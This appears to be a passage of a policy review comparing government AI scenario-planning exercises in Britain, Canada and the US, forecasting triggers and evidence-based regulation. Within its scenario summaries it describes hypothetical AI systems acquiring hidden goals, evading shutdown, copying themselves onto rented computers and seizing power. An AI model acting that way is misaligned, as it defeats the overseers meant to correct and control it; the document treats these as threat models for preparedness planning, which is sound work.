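| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is low only compared with other plausible outcomes for 2030. In Slow Burn, AI still writes nearly all software, but progress has slowed, cautious organisations give AI little freedom, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but open models have almost caught up with closed ones. Small businesses and criminals both benefit, and the criminals' attacks generally outpace defences.

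AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most of the work, and allied countries share safety standards in response to dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, employers replace staff with AI, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and the fall in spending cancels almost all the growth expected from AI.

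Catastrophe appears mainly in Take-Off. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system has acquired hidden goals during training. Governments in an arms race dismiss warnings and let this system run critical systems. The scenario ends there, but a short outlook to 2040 adds that the AI might take extreme measures to keep its power, which in the worst case could threaten humanity's existence. A smaller loss of control occurs in Open Frontier, where rogue systems gather resources, evade shutdown and interrupt services, although AI is much less capable than in Take-Off.

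Extinction is therefore one possible outcome of one scenario, and it appears alongside unemployment, cyberattacks and dependence on foreign companies. This keeps separate the uncertainties that critics say the extinction framing merges. But it does little to help officials plan for the catastrophe itself.

The office assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. It also leaves out new British policies, so that a department can add its own plan to each scenario and see what changes. Departments can instead pick the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, or test a plan against a shock, such as the discovery that agreed safety checks do not work.

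The Department of Health and Social Care tried this with three of the five scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its staff refined the scenarios by interviewing clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry. They assumed that AI would become advanced because they wanted to know how the health system would cope with it. Leaving out the two slow futures had the same effect on the test as giving them a probability of zero, so staff could not find out whether a plan would waste money if progress stalled.

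### A Canadian workshop on worse futures

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

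The organisers combined five rates of progress, two degrees of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to make 30 scenarios. They picked five, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. In one, AI stalls near its present level. In another, it advances rapidly but stays just short of matching people at everything. In the other three, superintelligence arrives by 2030, as several systems that people control, a single system that people control, or one or more systems that nobody controls. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think people are very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence that soon, but they included the controllable versions because some companies and politicians are counting on them.

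The discussions also showed how existing loyalties can shape a scenario exercise. When participants imagined that only the United States had a controllable superintelligence, they argued about how much good it would do and named nuclear war as the main risk. When they imagined that only China had the same technology, nobody named a benefit, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Canadians may have good reasons to prefer an American superpower, but the exercise assumed a division between trustworthy and reckless states without testing it.

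Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into two lists. "No regrets" actions, such as monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening computer systems against attack, would help in most or all of the scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as an international agreement that could stop the development of superintelligence, would prevent the worst outcome of a particular scenario. Governments would normally adopt the first list and keep the second in reserve. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both at once, because AI could advance suddenly and they consider the cost of acting now modest.

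Starting early makes sense for emergency plans and for research on how to verify a treaty, because both take years. But some of the bets conflict. The list includes removing regulations that slow the adoption of AI if progress stalls, and setting international limits on adoption if progress is rapid and people are losing their role in decisions. A government can prepare for limits it may never impose, but it cannot encourage and restrain the same use of AI at once. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also don't estimate what the whole programme would cost.

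### Forecasts as a source of scenarios

Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND study collected the changing forecasts for AGI, advise officials to use such forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for. American defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether such a crisis is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether they are ready. AGI within a few years is plausible and would matter, and officials are probably not ready for it.

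A forecast is also more useful if it estimates how a decision would change the probability. A minister who hears that an event is 20 per cent likely does not learn whether a new policy would reduce that to 5 per cent or leave it unchanged.

Policies need different kinds of evidence, so Sarma and colleagues recommend different times to act:

| Type of policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, before its release |
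| Research, computing and training of specialists | Continuously, whatever the forecasts say |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When employment or wages change, with the payment system already in place |

Sarma and colleagues also suggest concrete triggers that would make officials reconsider plans based on slow progress, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects without help, or automating a substantial part of more than half of AI research. They don't propose that either event should automatically bring in a new law, because they doubt that anyone can choose the right response years in advance. They point out that AI had already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests whose designers had expected them to last for years, and that no single milestone had led to a dramatic change of policy.

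Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the study's text. The human researchers planned it, revised the drafts and checked every reference, and found that the models had sometimes invented sources or confused different ideas. Readers can judge the advice about triggers whoever wrote it. However, Sarma and colleagues also say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and all three companies have a stake in forecasts of AGI.

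### From a scenario to a list of capabilities

A minister who knows that a plan fails in the Take-Off scenario still has to work out whom to hire or which law to pass. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this, adapted from defence and homeland security.

Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials do not need the probability of this to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it order a cloud company to shut the computers down. Each answer is something the government must be able to do, which Mengesha and colleagues call a capability. Their method has five steps:

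1. Choose the types of crisis to prepare for. They chose loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks with the help of AI, and cyberattacks with the help of AI.
2. Pick three yes-or-no features for each type, such as whether anyone intends the outcome, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.
3. List the capabilities, pairing an action with a target. "Cut off" and "a model in public use" make one capability.
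4. Judge each capability in each scenario. Would it be needed? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Could anything replace it? How well would it work, and how much harm would it do to other people?
5. Rank the capabilities by a rule that matches the government's aims. A government might favour whatever helps in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or only what it could not do without in the worst ones.

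The usual alternative is to rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Influenza was at the top of Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and the government did not plan for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Planners who focused on capabilities would have asked what the government needed to be able to do in several different pandemics.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The order changed when they counted only capabilities that could alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, and cutting off models in use in 32 per cent. If the pattern holds in a larger study, a government could begin by naming a lead agency for each type of crisis,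 before ministers have decided how cautious to be.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, there would be only about a 28 per cent chance that all 12 would work. Having half the capabilities might therefore provide much less than half the protection. The raters also thought existing agencies could improvise more of the response to a biological attack or a cyberattack than to a loss of control.

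Mengesha and colleagues put little weight on these rankings. Nobody has contained a runaway AI system, so the ratings are informed guesses. The method identifies what any competent government would need, but someone would still have to check what a particular government already has.

### Policies for both kinds of future

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reach a list of policies from the other direction. They expect AI to remain under human control, and ask what would still be worth doing if they were wrong. They divide resilience policies into four groups:

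| Group | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press and fair labour markets | Would still help |
| Building knowledge and institutions | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Would still help |
| Direct defences | Early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Would still help |
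| Spreading AI and authority | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Might make it harder to control |

They recommend all four groups of policies, but want governments to pursue the last group cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is easier for some policies in that group than for others. If AI became more dangerous, a government could merge its regulators within a year, but it could not recall an open model.

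Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect much from compromise on the last group. Defence against a superintelligence calls for central control, while defence against people who misuse AI calls for power to be spread more widely. A government that compromised by licensing ten companies might satisfy neither side. They think no compromise is needed on the other three groups.

They tested that hope with some of their best-known opponents. *AI 2027* is a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, published in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It ends with superintelligent AI causing either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That November the two groups issued a joint statement. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, began with the gap between them: one side expects AI to transform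 the world radically within a decade, and the other expects gradual growth like that from earlier inventions. According to an AI-generated abstract of Kapoor and colleagues' statement, both sides accept these points:

- AI's economic effect will be comparable to the internet's.
- AI may still fail at some routine tasks in 2029, and would then be unsuitable wherever errors are intolerable.
- Nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, so safety cannot depend on training alone.
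- AI should not control critical systems on its own.
- Developers should be open about their work, and independent auditors should check it.
- Governments need the ability to track AI progress.
- Nobody should let AI improve itself recursively without monitoring.
- The spread of useful AI through the economy is good.

These agreements are substantive. Sceptics of superintelligence agreed to guard against runaway self-improvement, and people who fear extinction agreed that most uses of AI should spread. The main disagreement remains. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which, in its view, Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about the limits of AI would no longer apply.

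Another attempt starts from shared goals. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that rival states must be secure enough to let this happen. Few people in any camp would object to either goal, but they would still disagree about whether export controls, open models or a treaty would achieve it.

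### What a set of scenarios can hide

A plan can pass every test because nobody wrote the scenario in which it would fail. The British set of five scenarios stops before its worst outcome, so a department could plan successfully for all five without considering what it would do after losing control of the power grid. Mengesha and colleagues' method reduces this danger by covering every combination of the chosen features, but it cannot account for a feature that nobody thought to include.

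Adding extreme cases creates the opposite problem, because readers may treat the scenarios as equally likely. American homeland security planners once used 15 scenarios to decide which capabilities the country needed, and 12 of them involved terrorism. Counting each scenario equally would have given terrorism 80 per cent of the weight, regardless of how likely an attack was.

The AI scenario sets differ in the same way. A policy that helped only if AI surpassed human experts by 2030 would be useful in three of the five Canadian scenarios and one of the five British ones. Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe scenario whenever several fitted the same combination, and most of their collection does not fit Slow Burn. They acknowledge that leaving scenarios unweighted is itself a choice.

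Scenarios can also influence the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Chip companies adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A story in which the United States and China race to superintelligence could likewise lead each government to believe that the other has already started racing.

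### Are the agreed policies too weak?

If audits, incident reports and transparency rules cut the chance of losing control of AI by a tenth, someone who had put it at 50 per cent would now put it at 45 and still see an emergency. They would find the policies everyone can accept far from enough. The joint statement shows this difficulty, since its authors agreed on preventing unmonitored self-improvement but not on what to do if the monitors found something alarming.

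In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen asked for much more: a deal between the major powers that would stretch the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe Kokotajlo and Larsen's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves time to make it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nonproliferation makes society more fragile, have not accepted any such agreement as common ground.

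Weak measures can still make strong ones possible. A treaty would need inspectors, incident records and officials who understand the technology, and the agreed policies would supply all three. They would also let sceptics see evidence that might change their minds. The danger is that politicians will stop at the weak measures, as some state legislators may have intended to do with their early AI rules.

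### Will a trigger fire in time?

The British scenarios cite measurements that can be used to check one of RAND's triggers. The measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimates how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. This time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

If a project of several weeks means at least 80 hours of work, the task length measured in February would have to double nearly three times to reach the trigger. The Government Office for Science cites a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean reaching it in September 2027. But the two measurements imply a doubling roughly every three months, which would mean the autumn of 2026. At that faster rate, a government that needed a year to prepare would have had to start before the February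 measurement existed.

The date also depends on how the trigger is worded. A model that finishes a project half the time is much less useful, and perhaps less dangerous, than one that finishes it nine times in ten, so a trigger has to specify the success rate. People who dislike the consequences of meeting the trigger will have a reason to dispute the measurement. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block a coordinated response, as they have in climate negotiations, and their own method does not determine when a government should act.

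A demonstration of capability can change policy quickly, as it did in June 2026 when the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models. A published, agreed trigger for intervention would have made that decision easier to predict and challenge, even if the government had acted no sooner.

### Does waiting for evidence favour inaction?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments that demand too much evidence before regulating will systematically neglect certain risks. Harms that are new or hard to measure leave little evidence, and AI companies control much of what exists. Fossil fuel companies, like cigarette companies in the 1950s, called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues want early rules that produce evidence, for instance by requiring developers to register their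 models and report incidents.

The history gives reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, and the examples come from industries whose products turned out to be deadly. Early regulation also has drawbacks that are hard to see because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. Evidence can therefore be missing about the harms of early regulation as well as the harms of delay.

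Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk from misaligned AI to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either 0 or 100 per cent, and further observations settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor think research might likewise show that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. The comparison supports more research, but it gives less reason to think waiting is safe, because astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and could watch the asteroid without affecting it. AI researchers don't have such a date, and they may only be able to get the most informative evidence by building more capable systems.

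The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs for a large group of countries, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on little evidence may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The review leaves the choice of policy to governments. Evidence can also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the January 2025 edition needed two updates before the end of that year because AI had advanced faster than an annual review could track. A second full edition came out in February 2026.

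Requiring companies to disclose evidence is a partial solution that Narayanan and Kapoor support, as do Casper and his colleagues. Disclosure rules are much less burdensome than a ban and would be useful whether the danger proved large or small. A government would still have to decide how long to let development continue while it studies what the companies disclose.

### Which exercises changed a decision?

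The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its scenarios widely to test policies, but in its account of that use it names no policy that a department changed as a result. The health department's case study describes how staff adapted the scenarios but ends before any decision. The Canadian workshop produced recommendations, and Mengesha and colleagues produced a pilot. Rodriguez and Cox report that *AI 2027* had millions of readers, including Vance, but its readership is not evidence that it affected American policy.

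Scenarios have changed decisions in other fields. The water agency in Southern California revised its plan after RAND tested it. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested how 19 large banks would cope with a deeper recession, and required ten of them to raise about $75 billion in new capital. Officials had decided before the test that any bank short of capital would have to find more. The homeland security scenarios also had practical effects, some of them unwelcome. Mengesha and colleagues say these scenarios kept shaping the country's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

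A government that wanted the same effect for AI could decide before an exercise how it would act on the results. For example, before testing a plan against the Take-Off scenario, a health department could agree to provide a manual backup for any hospital system that could not run for a week without AI. It could also publish its plan and budget before and after the exercise, so that outsiders could see what changed.
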